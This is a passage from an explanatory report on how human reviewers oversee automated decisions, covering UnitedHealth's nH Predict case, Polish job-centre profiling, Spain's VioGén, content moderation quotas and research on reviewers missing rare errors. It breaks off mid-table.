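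A target like this penalises staff for departing from the estimate, whether or not they are right. If it applied to each stay, a projection of 20 days would leave them less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average, an employee with 50 such patients would have 10 extra days to divide among them. After using those days, the employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

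A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, denied that the company uses the tool to make coverage decisions, in a statement quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The spokesperson said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that the company decides coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. If so, the staff made their own decisions and used the projection only as background. But an estimate that is officially only a guide can still strongly influence staff if managers judge them by how closely they follow it.

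The surviving legal claims rest on UnitedHealth's statement in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The patients allege that the company used software instead. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that dispute for later, but required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. Those documents could show whether UnitedHealth penalized employees for disagreeing with the tool. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code.

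The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show that staff accepted wrong projections, because the company may have changed other policies at the same time. There are no public figures on how often staff departed from the projected stay or how often the projection was wrong.

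The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, with the case expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (August 2026) opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence about the premiums members paid.

### Polish job centres

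Counsellors in Polish job centres, unlike the doctors who signed PxDx refusals, were in a position to judge the cases before them. From 2014 to 2019 they used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions. About a third were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most training and employment programmes. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the profile.

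Counsellors hardly ever changed the profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 labour ministry letter that gives an override rate of 0.58%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how and had at some point thought it worthwhile.

The counsellors had the authority, and they had better information than the software because they were talking to the person concerned, but they had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people.

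A counsellor who overrode a profile also had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a non-profit that studies automated decisions, staff mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

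Moving someone out of the third profile could also mean more work for the counsellor. Counsellors met people in that profile as rarely as twice a year, and people in the second profile as often as once a week. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that not having to take care of the third group was "a big plus".

The counsellor had little to gain from disagreeing with a profile. Jobseekers had no procedure for appealing against their profiles, and some didn't know they had been profiled, so a counsellor who accepted a wrong profile was unlikely to be challenged over it.

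Trust in the software does not convincingly explain the low override rate. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. A useless tool can still sort people correctly by its own rules, and nobody measured how many profiles were wrong. If 5% were wrong, counsellors corrected at most about 12% of the errors by overriding. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, also considers more than people's tendency to trust machines, and identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how staff oversee the system.

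The log also doesn't record some of the counsellors' influence, because they entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions themselves. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor might tick "too much competition" for a homeless person and another "health restrictions". A counsellor who disagreed with the likely result could choose different answers without having to justify them or seeing a warning on the screen. We would expect this from the incentive condition when the official way of disagreeing is burdensome. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska show that counsellors had this freedom, but not how often they used it to change a profile.

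### Spanish police and VioGén

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man whom a woman has reported for violence will attack her again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a process that takes at least a couple of hours. The officer goes through a form with the woman (39 items in that version) and can also consult witnesses and police databases. Officers therefore had time to examine a case, but they could only raise the score, so they lacked the authority to correct one they thought was too high.

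The 95% acceptance rate that the EDPS cites comes from an external audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) describes as relying on limited data. The figure is older than the audit, since AlgorithmWatch had already attributed it to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave about the same figure in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), though they may have been repeating the old one. The figure also applies to earlier versions of the system, since the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a new protocol and a new platform, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025.

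If the 95% figure is right, officers overrode the score nearly nine times as often as Polish counsellors did. All of those overrides raised the score. The rules barred anyone from lowering a score that was too high, so the catch rate for those errors was zero.

Some scores were probably too low. According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star, 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. The same article cites a New York Times finding that 55 of the victims in 98 killings the judiciary had reviewed had a negligible or low score. But a woman can come to harm even if her low score was reasonable. An official in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that about one in 10,000 women who report a partner is later killed, so even a careful officer would struggle to pick out those cases in advance.

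A 2017 study by that official and his colleagues gives a better idea of how much room there was for correction. Given one woman who was attacked again and one who was not, VioGén scored the first woman higher between 66% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An officer with good judgement and knowledge of the case could presumably have improved on many of those scores.

The reason officers so rarely raised a score is less clear than in the Polish case. A higher level commits the police to more work, ranging from occasional discreet checks at the lowest level to guarding the woman's house at the highest, but no study has shown that this deters officers. Lack of expertise is at least as plausible an explanation. Nearly 30,000 police officers and other officials had access to VioGén in 2018, while the Guardia Civil, one of the two national forces that use it, had only 654 specialists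 in its teams for women and children in 2017. An officer without that training may have had good reason to trust the score over their own guess.

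## Content moderation: seconds per item and quality scores based on agreement

Content moderators, who decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules, often have less than half a minute per item, while Polish counsellors had about five minutes per interview. Many moderators are also scored on how often their answers match a second checker's, so disagreeing can reduce their pay. The time pressure and the scoring could both lead moderators to accept whatever the software suggests, but in much of content moderation the software makes no suggestion or acts without a moderator.

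### Where moderators meet the machine's verdict

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes a typical process. When a user uploads a video, software compares it with a database of known prohibited material and blocks any copy. If nothing matches, the platform publishes the video, usually within seconds. A classifier (software that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule) may then flag the video, or another user may report it. If the classifier's estimate is high enough, some platforms let it remove the video at once. Otherwise the video joins a queue for a human moderator and may stay visible until the moderator reaches it. Users can normally appeal against a removal. Platforms also check the quality of decisions by having someone re-judge a sample.

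A moderator can rubber-stamp the software's verdict only at the stages where there is a verdict and the moderator knows it.

| Stage | Who decides | Can the person accept a machine's verdict by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against known material | Software | No, because nobody reviews the item |
| Automatic removal | Software | No, unless the user appeals |
| Classifier flag | Moderator | Yes, if the moderator knows the software flagged the item |
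| User report | Moderator | No, unless the screen also shows a classifier's opinion |
| Quality audit | Quality analyst | No, but the analyst can accept the moderator's answer by default |
| Appeal against an automatic removal | Moderator | Yes, if the moderator knows the software removed the item |

According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook's reviewers work through a mixture of user reports and items selected by software. If the screen doesn't distinguish between them, reviewers can infer from an item's presence in the queue only that a user or the software found it suspicious. Some reviewers also have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, which draws attention to those words but doesn't recommend removing the post.

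Even moderators who see the flag may have good reason to agree with it most of the time. Ofcom reports that Meta orders its queue by how likely an item is to break the rules, how fast it is spreading and how much harm it could do. The more weight Meta gives to likelihood, the more real violations there will be near the front of the queue, and the more flags a careful moderator will confirm.

### Targets of 900 videos a day

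The best-known figures come from Bogotá, where the outsourcing company Teleperformance employed moderators for TikTok. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok’s boom* (2022) draws on interviews with nine moderators. One of them, whom the Bureau calls Álvaro, had to get through 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each. He worked from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks, which left 28 seconds per video, including the time needed to choose an answer.

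Álvaro once received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance" after watching only 700 videos in a shift, an average of 36 seconds each. Other moderators had targets of 900 to 1,000, though one who handled videos of up to a minute had a target of 200 to 250. TikTok and Teleperformance did not respond to the detailed allegations, but both said in statements that they were committed to their workers' wellbeing.

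Conditions in TikTok's London office appear to have been similar. For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former workers there, with support from a trade union. Moderators initially had a target of 1,000 videos a day, which TikTok later changed to 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds each. They had to watch every video to the end, mostly at double speed. At that speed a 40-second video takes 20 seconds, which leaves about one second for the decision. Moderators could take up to a minute to check the guidelines, but a full minute used up the time for nearly three videos.

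Both groups of workers were small and anonymous, and the London interviews took place before TikTok's August 2025 layoffs. But the groups worked in different countries, partly for different employers, and described nearly the same pace.

In 2020 Accenture, a Facebook contractor, told its moderators in North America, including those who reviewed images of child abuse, to spend 6.3 hours a day on active review instead of 5.5, according to The Intercept's *Weeks After PTSD Settlement, Facebook Moderators Ordered to Spend More Time Viewing*. Facebook said it had not increased its guidance on hours for any contractor. More hours of review mean more exposure to distressing material, but they don't by themselves mean less time per item. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarises earlier research on outsourced moderators in general, who typically review hundreds of items a day and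 decide each in seconds, applying complex, often-changing rules from memory.

Quotas like these leave moderators too little time per case, as Naito's inequality describes. Moderators also have to answer for any decision a checker disagrees with.

### How a quality score works

In a typical quality audit, an auditor re-judges a sample of a moderator's decisions and counts each mismatch as an error. If the auditor looks at 50 decisions and disagrees with six, the moderator scores 88%.

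In Bogotá, moderators could earn a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary if they met conditions on accuracy, output and punctuality. In London, moderators had to score above 90%. A former moderator whom Gebrekidan calls Julius said that quality analysts settled disagreements about a post, and that managers put people on a performance improvement plan if they scored below 90% at least three times in a row. He described the plan as a way of letting workers go. Moderators could dispute an error, which led to long and stressful exchanges about who was right. They also competed with each other, and someone who scored 0.2% higher might get a bonus that a colleague missed.

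A quality score based on agreement with auditors rewards moderators for predicting the auditor's answer. Suppose a post quotes a racial slur in order to condemn it. The moderator thinks the rules allow the post, but expects seven out of ten auditors to remove it. If an auditor checks the decision, leaving the post up has a 70% chance of being marked as an error, compared with 30% for removing it. A moderator who needs the bonus therefore has a reason to remove a post they think the rules allow.

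Rewarding moderators for predicting auditors' answers isn't always bad. Platforms want different moderators to treat the same post alike, and if auditors apply the rules correctly, predicting their answers leads to the same decisions as applying the rules. The score does harm when auditors make predictable mistakes, because moderators then learn to copy them.

A quality score based on agreement with auditors can favour accepting the software's verdict, even if the auditors are always right. Suppose a classifier is right about 92% of the posts it flags for removal. A moderator who removes every flagged post without looking scores 92% and easily meets the daily target. A more careful colleague leaves up half of the wrongly flagged posts, but also 5% of those that do break the rules. Out of 100 flagged posts, the colleague is right about 4 of the 8 wrongly flagged ones and an average of 87.4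 of the other 92, for a score of 91.4%.

With these numbers, the score correctly reflects that the careful moderator adds slightly more errors than they remove. But a manager who sees only the total cannot tell that one of the two moderators isn't reviewing anything. The catch rate would show this, since it is 50% for the careful moderator and zero for the other.

Small audits also penalise people for bad luck. A moderator who agrees with the auditor 92% of the time has about a one in five chance of scoring below 90% on a random sample of 50 items. A moderator this close to the threshold would find it hard to defend an unusual decision.

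### What the published error rates count

In 2020 the Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern business school estimated that Facebook made 300,000 moderation mistakes a day. This is still the most widely repeated error figure, though it is now mainly of historical interest. According to ITPro's *Study calls for Facebook to stop outsourcing content moderation*, the estimate came from multiplying the three million items that users and software flagged each day by Facebook's own reported error rate of 10%. It doesn't separate wrongful removals from violations that moderators left up. It also can't show how often moderators confirmed the software's mistaken flags, because users flagged many of the items.

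The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Meta uses the "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically removed content that it later restores. In the first half of 2025, this was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook posts, excluding advertisements and sales listings, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian.

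Meta warns that removing some of the restored posts was not a mistake, and that some posts removed by mistake are never restored. The rate also excludes violations the software missed and every decision a person made.

The same report gives complaints by type of rule. The last column shows the number of posts Facebook restored after a complaint, divided by the number of complaints. It is approximate, since some complaints and restorations relate to earlier periods.

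| Reason for removal | Posts removed in the EU | Removed automatically | Restored, per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16 |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 35 |

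Facebook restored posts less often in the categories where people made most of the decisions. This may mean that people made fewer mistakes than the software. But the people handling appeals may also be reluctant to contradict a colleague, or may find it harder to say that a removal for bullying was clearly wrong. The report doesn't separate appeals against automated removals from appeals against human ones, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

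People can also complain when Facebook leaves up a post they reported. They did so 1.9 million times, and Facebook then removed the post in about 10% of cases.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a broader measure, the share of all removals, by people or software, that were correct. Worldwide, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. The older estimate was similar, at 10%, but it covered decisions on flagged items, while Meta's figure covers only removals and doesn't measure violations that stayed up.

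TikTok's figures look better but are harder to interpret. The company claimed 99.2% accuracy for its moderation in the EU in *Digital Services Act* (2025), a summary of its report for the first half of 2025. For the second half, the trade publication Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The two numbers may not measure the same thing, since the first describes TikTok's moderation systems in general and the second only automated decisions. If they do, the error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%. "Confirmed" could mean that someone re-examined the decisions, or only that no user successfully challenged them.

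Reversals on appeal are much more common. The European Commission says that since the Act began to apply, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems. Users can also go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026), which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. In the year to March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. It overturned 70% of 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, according to Euronews (2026).

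As with insurance appeals, these cases are not a random sample. The hate speech figure still suggests that platforms leave up many posts that a second reader would remove, but it doesn't show whether a moderator, a classifier or both made the original decision.

### Fewer moderators

Platforms now make most removals without a moderator. In the first quarter of 2026, software made 96.7% of TikTok's 184 million removals worldwide, according to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026). TikTok later restored 8.8 million videos, about 5% of the total. In the EU, it removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. The number of moderators covering the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in the figures TikTok reported in October 2024 to 3,738 in its latest report. But Social Media Today notes that the latest number is 64 higher than half a year earlier.

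TikTok says its software removes videos on its own only when it is highly confident, and sends ambiguous cases to people. For example, a classifier may not be able to tell kombucha from alcohol, or a religious symbol from an extremist logo. Software is also fast. In South Korea, where it made about 87% of removals, more than half of the removed videos had no views.

Meta makes the stronger claim that newer software is more accurate than its existing reviewers. In its third-quarter report, it said that large language models had outperformed both its existing software and its human reviewers in a test on detecting fake celebrity accounts. It plans to move to such models over the next few years and to use less human review where they work well. A daily.dev summary of a TechCrunch article adds that in early tests Meta's systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human teams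 and cut error rates by more than 60%. People will still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals against account closures.

The company ran these tests itself, in areas it chose. Finding twice as many violations is a clear improvement only if the software doesn't also remove many more innocent posts. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Meta has replaced about half of its human moderation and aims for more than 90% automation by late 2026. Meta's integrity reports don't include either number, so both need confirmation.

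Some moderators dispute that software can do the work. One of the first people TikTok hired as a moderator in London told Gebrekidan that "massive leakages" had let harmful videos through unchecked. Software can also flag acceptable content by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

Automation makes it harder to compare people with machines. If software takes the obvious cases, moderators get the ambiguous ones and will make more mistakes per case, even if they are as good as before. Automation also leaves less room for rubber-stamping. When software removes a video on its own, the problem is that no person reviewed it.

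### Signs of haste and signs of default acceptance

Workers' accounts are good evidence that TikTok's moderators had to hurry, but they don't show that moderators accepted the software's decisions by default. None of the published error rates gives the share of classifier flags that moderators confirmed, or the share of mistaken flags they caught.

Haste might even lead moderators to dismiss correct flags, as it can with fraud analysts. When moderators remove a post, they record which rule it broke, because platforms use those labels to train their software. If leaving a post up requires no label, a moderator in a hurry would let through violations that the classifier had found.

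A TikTok moderator in Colombia, whom The Bureau of Investigative Journalism calls Claudia, described making decisions on some videos without properly looking at them. Videos of people eating live animals had triggered a phobia, and when one came up she would cover her screen and wait ten seconds. She was protecting herself from a kind of video she had already seen many times, not deferring to software, and she may well have known the right answer.

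If reviewers accepted flags by default, the effects would extend beyond individual posts, because Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers and reassess their accuracy. If reviewers confirm mistaken flags without looking, those mistakes enter the records as correct answers. The classifier then appears more accurate than it is, which gives the company another reason to remove the reviewers.

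## Why reviewers miss errors that are rare

Reviewers can miss errors simply because errors are rare, even without a quota or a score that punishes disagreement. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. When fewer images contain a target, such as a knife in a suitcase or a tumour in a breast X-ray, the same person looking at the same kind of image misses a larger share of the targets. For someone who reviews automated decisions, the target is a wrong output. A miss is accepting a wrong output, and a false alarm is overriding a correct one. The catch rate is one minus the miss rate.

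### Tools among everyday objects

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, a rough imitation of X-rayed baggage. A tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when they appeared in 50% of the pictures, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. In the 1% condition, each person looked at 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which contained a tool.

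Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no" begin to give up each search sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert later added a second cause. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that Wolfe and Van Wert's model has two thresholds. The quitting threshold is how long someone searches before answering "no". The second, usually called the criterion, is how much evidence they need before answering "yes". Rarity lowers the quitting threshold and raises the criterion, and both changes produce more misses. More time per case could help a reviewer who stops too soon, but not one who sees the suspicious detail and decides it is probably nothing.

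Several findings suggest that stopping the search too soon only partly explains why people miss rare targets. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reproduces an abstract about a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as they would if they needed less evidence to say "yes", but their very frequent "yes" answers did not get faster. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people who continuously monitored a changing display. There was no separate picture to give up on, so an early "no" could not directly explain the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues forced people to answer more slowly, but this did not increase detection of rare targets.

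Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30% of cases contained a target with one in which 40 to 60% did. People's criterion for reporting a target was stricter in the rare-target conditions by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other things changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Small studies reported larger shifts in the criterion than big ones, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished, so the average shift may be too high. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

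### How much a perfect reasoner would miss

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates a person's ability from their willingness to say "yes". Suppose each machine output gives the reviewer a level of suspicion, x. For correct outputs, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong outputs, the same curve is shifted to the right by a distance d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the reviewer's sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, and if it is 4, the curves hardly overlap.

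The reviewer overrides every output whose x exceeds some criterion. To find the best one, let A again be the harm from a wrong output that stands and B the harm from a right output that the reviewer reverses. An override is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm it causes. This happens when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

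β = ((1 − p)/p) × (B/A)

For the two bell curves, that rule puts the criterion at

x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The miss rate is the part of the right-hand curve that lies below the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the part of the left-hand curve that lies above it. With d′ = 2 and equal harms, an ideal reviewer would get these results:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | β | Criterion (x) | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overridden |
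|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer in the last row is as perceptive as the one in the first and makes no reasoning mistakes. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. This reviewer catches about 10 of them and reverses about 5 correct outputs. A reviewer who kept the criterion at 1.00 would catch 84 errors but reverse about 1,570 correct outputs.

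When the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a rational reviewer lets most rare errors through unless the evidence is very clear. Employers who want those errors caught have to treat a miss as the worse mistake. If a miss does ten times the harm of a false override, the ideal reviewer at 1% prevalence misses 56% of errors. If it does 99 times the harm, β returns to 1, the miss rate to 16%, and the number of false overrides to 1,570.

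When the harms are equal, β is the same as the break-even ratio for a whole queue, so the ideal reviewer needs stronger evidence before rejecting an output as the software improves. If the machine's error rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the number of errors the ideal reviewer lets through falls only sixfold, from about 540 per 10,000 outputs to 90.

People respond to the consequences of errors, but less than this formula suggests they should. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that prevalence influenced them more than reward did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports an improvement. Resolving to be careful probably does little. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary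 control over this behaviour.

### The dispute over slips of the finger

Some misses may only be slips. Someone who has pressed the "no" key a hundred times in a row may press it again and realise a moment later that there was a hammer in the picture. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) by repeating the tool search with 20 young adults and giving half of them a key to reverse their previous answer.

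| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, without a correction key | Missed, with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that participants had noticed many of the rare tools but answered too fast. In the group without the key, answers leading up to a miss were on average 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a successful detection. Participants missed tools even though the experimenters had warned everyone not to answer "no" automatically.

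The correction key clearly helped, but the evidence that it eliminated the effect of prevalence is weaker. With the key, the miss rate was still two and a half times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. This difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

False alarms are another reason for doubt. Without the key, they fell from 0.70% of the pictures with no tool at 50% prevalence to 0.06% at 2%. If people had only started sometimes pressing "no" by accident when they meant "yes", misses would have risen, but false alarms wouldn't have fallen by more than nine-tenths. A stricter criterion for answering "yes" explains both changes. Applying the signal-detection model to the group averages gives a d′ of about 3.7 in all three conditions, which is consistent with a change in the criterion alone. An ideal observer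 with that sensitivity and equal costs would miss 3% of tools at 50% prevalence and 21% at 2%. The participants missed more than that in both conditions, but their miss rate rose by 21 percentage points, close to the ideal observer's 18. This calculation is rough because it rests on only a handful of false alarms.

In later experiments, slips explained the effect mostly in easy tasks. Rich and colleagues produced the effect with a very simple letter search that had two possible answers, and removed it by offering four, which makes it harder to get into the habit of pressing one key. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) had people look for guns and knives in realistic baggage images, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) attributes misses to perception. Its four experiments included eye tracking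 and tasks that showed images in rapid succession.

A reviewer can use an undo button to reverse an "accept" they immediately regret, but the button doesn't help if they have looked at a wrong decision and found it acceptable.

### Airport screeners and mammogram readers

Professionals with training and real responsibility also seem to miss more threats when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners examined X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. These items were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected them better in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since the set with many threats came late, but the result fits the laboratory findings.

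Breast cancer is far rarer in screening than most laboratory targets. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, North American screening programmes can expect three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Wolfe puts the miss rate in screening at around 20 or 30%, and suggests in Scientific American that about half of those misses may be due to rarity. At those rates, radiologists screening 100,000 women would miss 60 to 120 of 300 to 400 cancers, including 30 to 60 because cancer is rare. Wolfe extrapolated his estimate of half from experiments rather than counting individual cases.

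Some evidence points the other way. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003), which found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately image readers detected disease. They note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, while participants in their own experiment answered in under three seconds. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Measuring overall accuracy can also hide a change in the criterion, because a reader who becomes stricter misses more lesions but raises fewer false alarms.

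Expertise doesn't seem to protect readers in these studies. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion moved. Radiologists may also miss cancers for reasons unrelated to rarity. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24 to 36% of missed targets in mammograms were in areas the radiologist never searched.

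People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare, even if targets overall are not. In Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, players look for 78 prohibited items in simulated baggage X-rays. Players had a 92% success rate at finding items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only a 27% success rate for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The figures come from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a paper based on millions of searches. Nobody's safety depended on the game, and some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a fraud analyst or an underwriter could catch most errors but almost none of an unusual kind.

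### Tasks that resemble reviewing a decision

Most of these experiments involve finding a small object in a crowded picture. Someone reviewing a payment refusal usually knows which document to look at and must judge whether it supports the refusal. Checking identity documents is closer to that task, because the checker judges whether a photograph matches a face. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare. Its experiments did not support feedback as a remedy, because telling people whether each answer was right shifted their threshold for calling a pair a match when matches and mismatches were not equally common.

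People who label medical images, like reviewers of automated decisions, judge one item at a time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. Students who knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous missed, on average, 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

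A miss rate above 50% undermines the usual remedy of asking several people and going with the majority. If each person independently has a probability q of recognising a cancerous cell, a majority of three recognises it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

A majority vote of three independent reviewers is more likely to catch an error than a single reviewer only when each reviewer has a better than even chance of catching it. At the students' average of 48.9%, three people do slightly worse than one. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. At 10% prevalence, the miss rate rose as they increased the group from one to seven. An organisation that sends each automated decision to three reviewers and requires two of them to agree before overriding it could therefore catch fewer rare errors than it would with one reviewer.

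Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app that pays the best performers in image-labelling contests. Two-thirds of the images were unlabelled, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The others came with feedback, and the researchers varied how many of those were cancerous. When 20% were, people who gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities missed between 35 and 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When the feedback images were half cancerous, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images had not changed. What people had come to expect affected their answers to images whose true prevalence was the same. (Organisations can use this by planting seeded cases in a reviewer's queue.)

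Software trained on reviewers' decisions, such as Meta's classifiers, can also learn to miss these errors. Epping and colleagues combined yes-or-no answers from groups of nine people in the condition where few feedback images were cancerous. The resulting labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image-recognition models trained on those labels missed 24%.

*Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper about human bias in "learning to defer", cites the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Learning to defer means training software to decide which cases to pass to a person, and those decisions determine how rare errors are in the person's queue.

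Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the software sends the reviewer 1,000 outputs, including 60 of the errors. Errors then make up 6% of the reviewer's queue instead of 1%. The ideal reviewer with d′ = 2 would catch about 21 errors in this smaller queue, compared with about 10 if they reviewed all 10,000 outputs. The advantage depends on how well the software selects outputs, and it shrinks if those outputs are harder to judge.

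None of these studies varied how often an AI was wrong and then measured how many of its errors professional reviewers caught. An AI's recommendation could strengthen the low-prevalence effect, because the reviewer starts with a proposed answer that is nearly always right. It could also weaken the effect by pointing to the part of the file that deserves attention. Caruso and colleagues mention AI cues among the influences on the effect but did not include them in their statistical comparison.

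### When people widen the category instead

Rarity sometimes has the opposite effect, leading people to apply the rare category to things they had previously left out. In 2018 Levari and colleagues asked people to categorise coloured dots that ranged from mostly blue to mostly purple. At first the two colours were equally common. *When experience does not promote expertise* recounts that when blue dots became infrequent, people were more likely to call a purple dot blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change.

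Concept change would lead a reviewer to make more false overrides. For example, a moderator might check software that wrongly leaves some abusive posts up. If the software improves and such mistakes become rare, the moderator may begin to treat merely rude posts as abusive. The override rate could then stay the same even though the software's error rate had fallen, and a manager reading the log would not notice the improvement.

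Whether people become stricter or more lenient about what counts as a target seems to depend largely on whether they get feedback. People told after each answer whether it was right soon learn that "no" is nearly always correct. Without feedback, they have only their own answers to go by. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of "no" answers can make people doubt their idea of the target and broaden it. In their analysis, feedback after every case was associated with a criterion shift nearly one standard deviation larger than with no feedback.

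People can learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, but their participants still missed a larger share of tools when tools were rare, presumably because the screen told them how common tools would be. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* similarly says that feedback can determine the direction of prevalence's effect when people don't already know the prevalence.

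| What the person knows | Task | Usual result when targets become rare |
|---|---|---|
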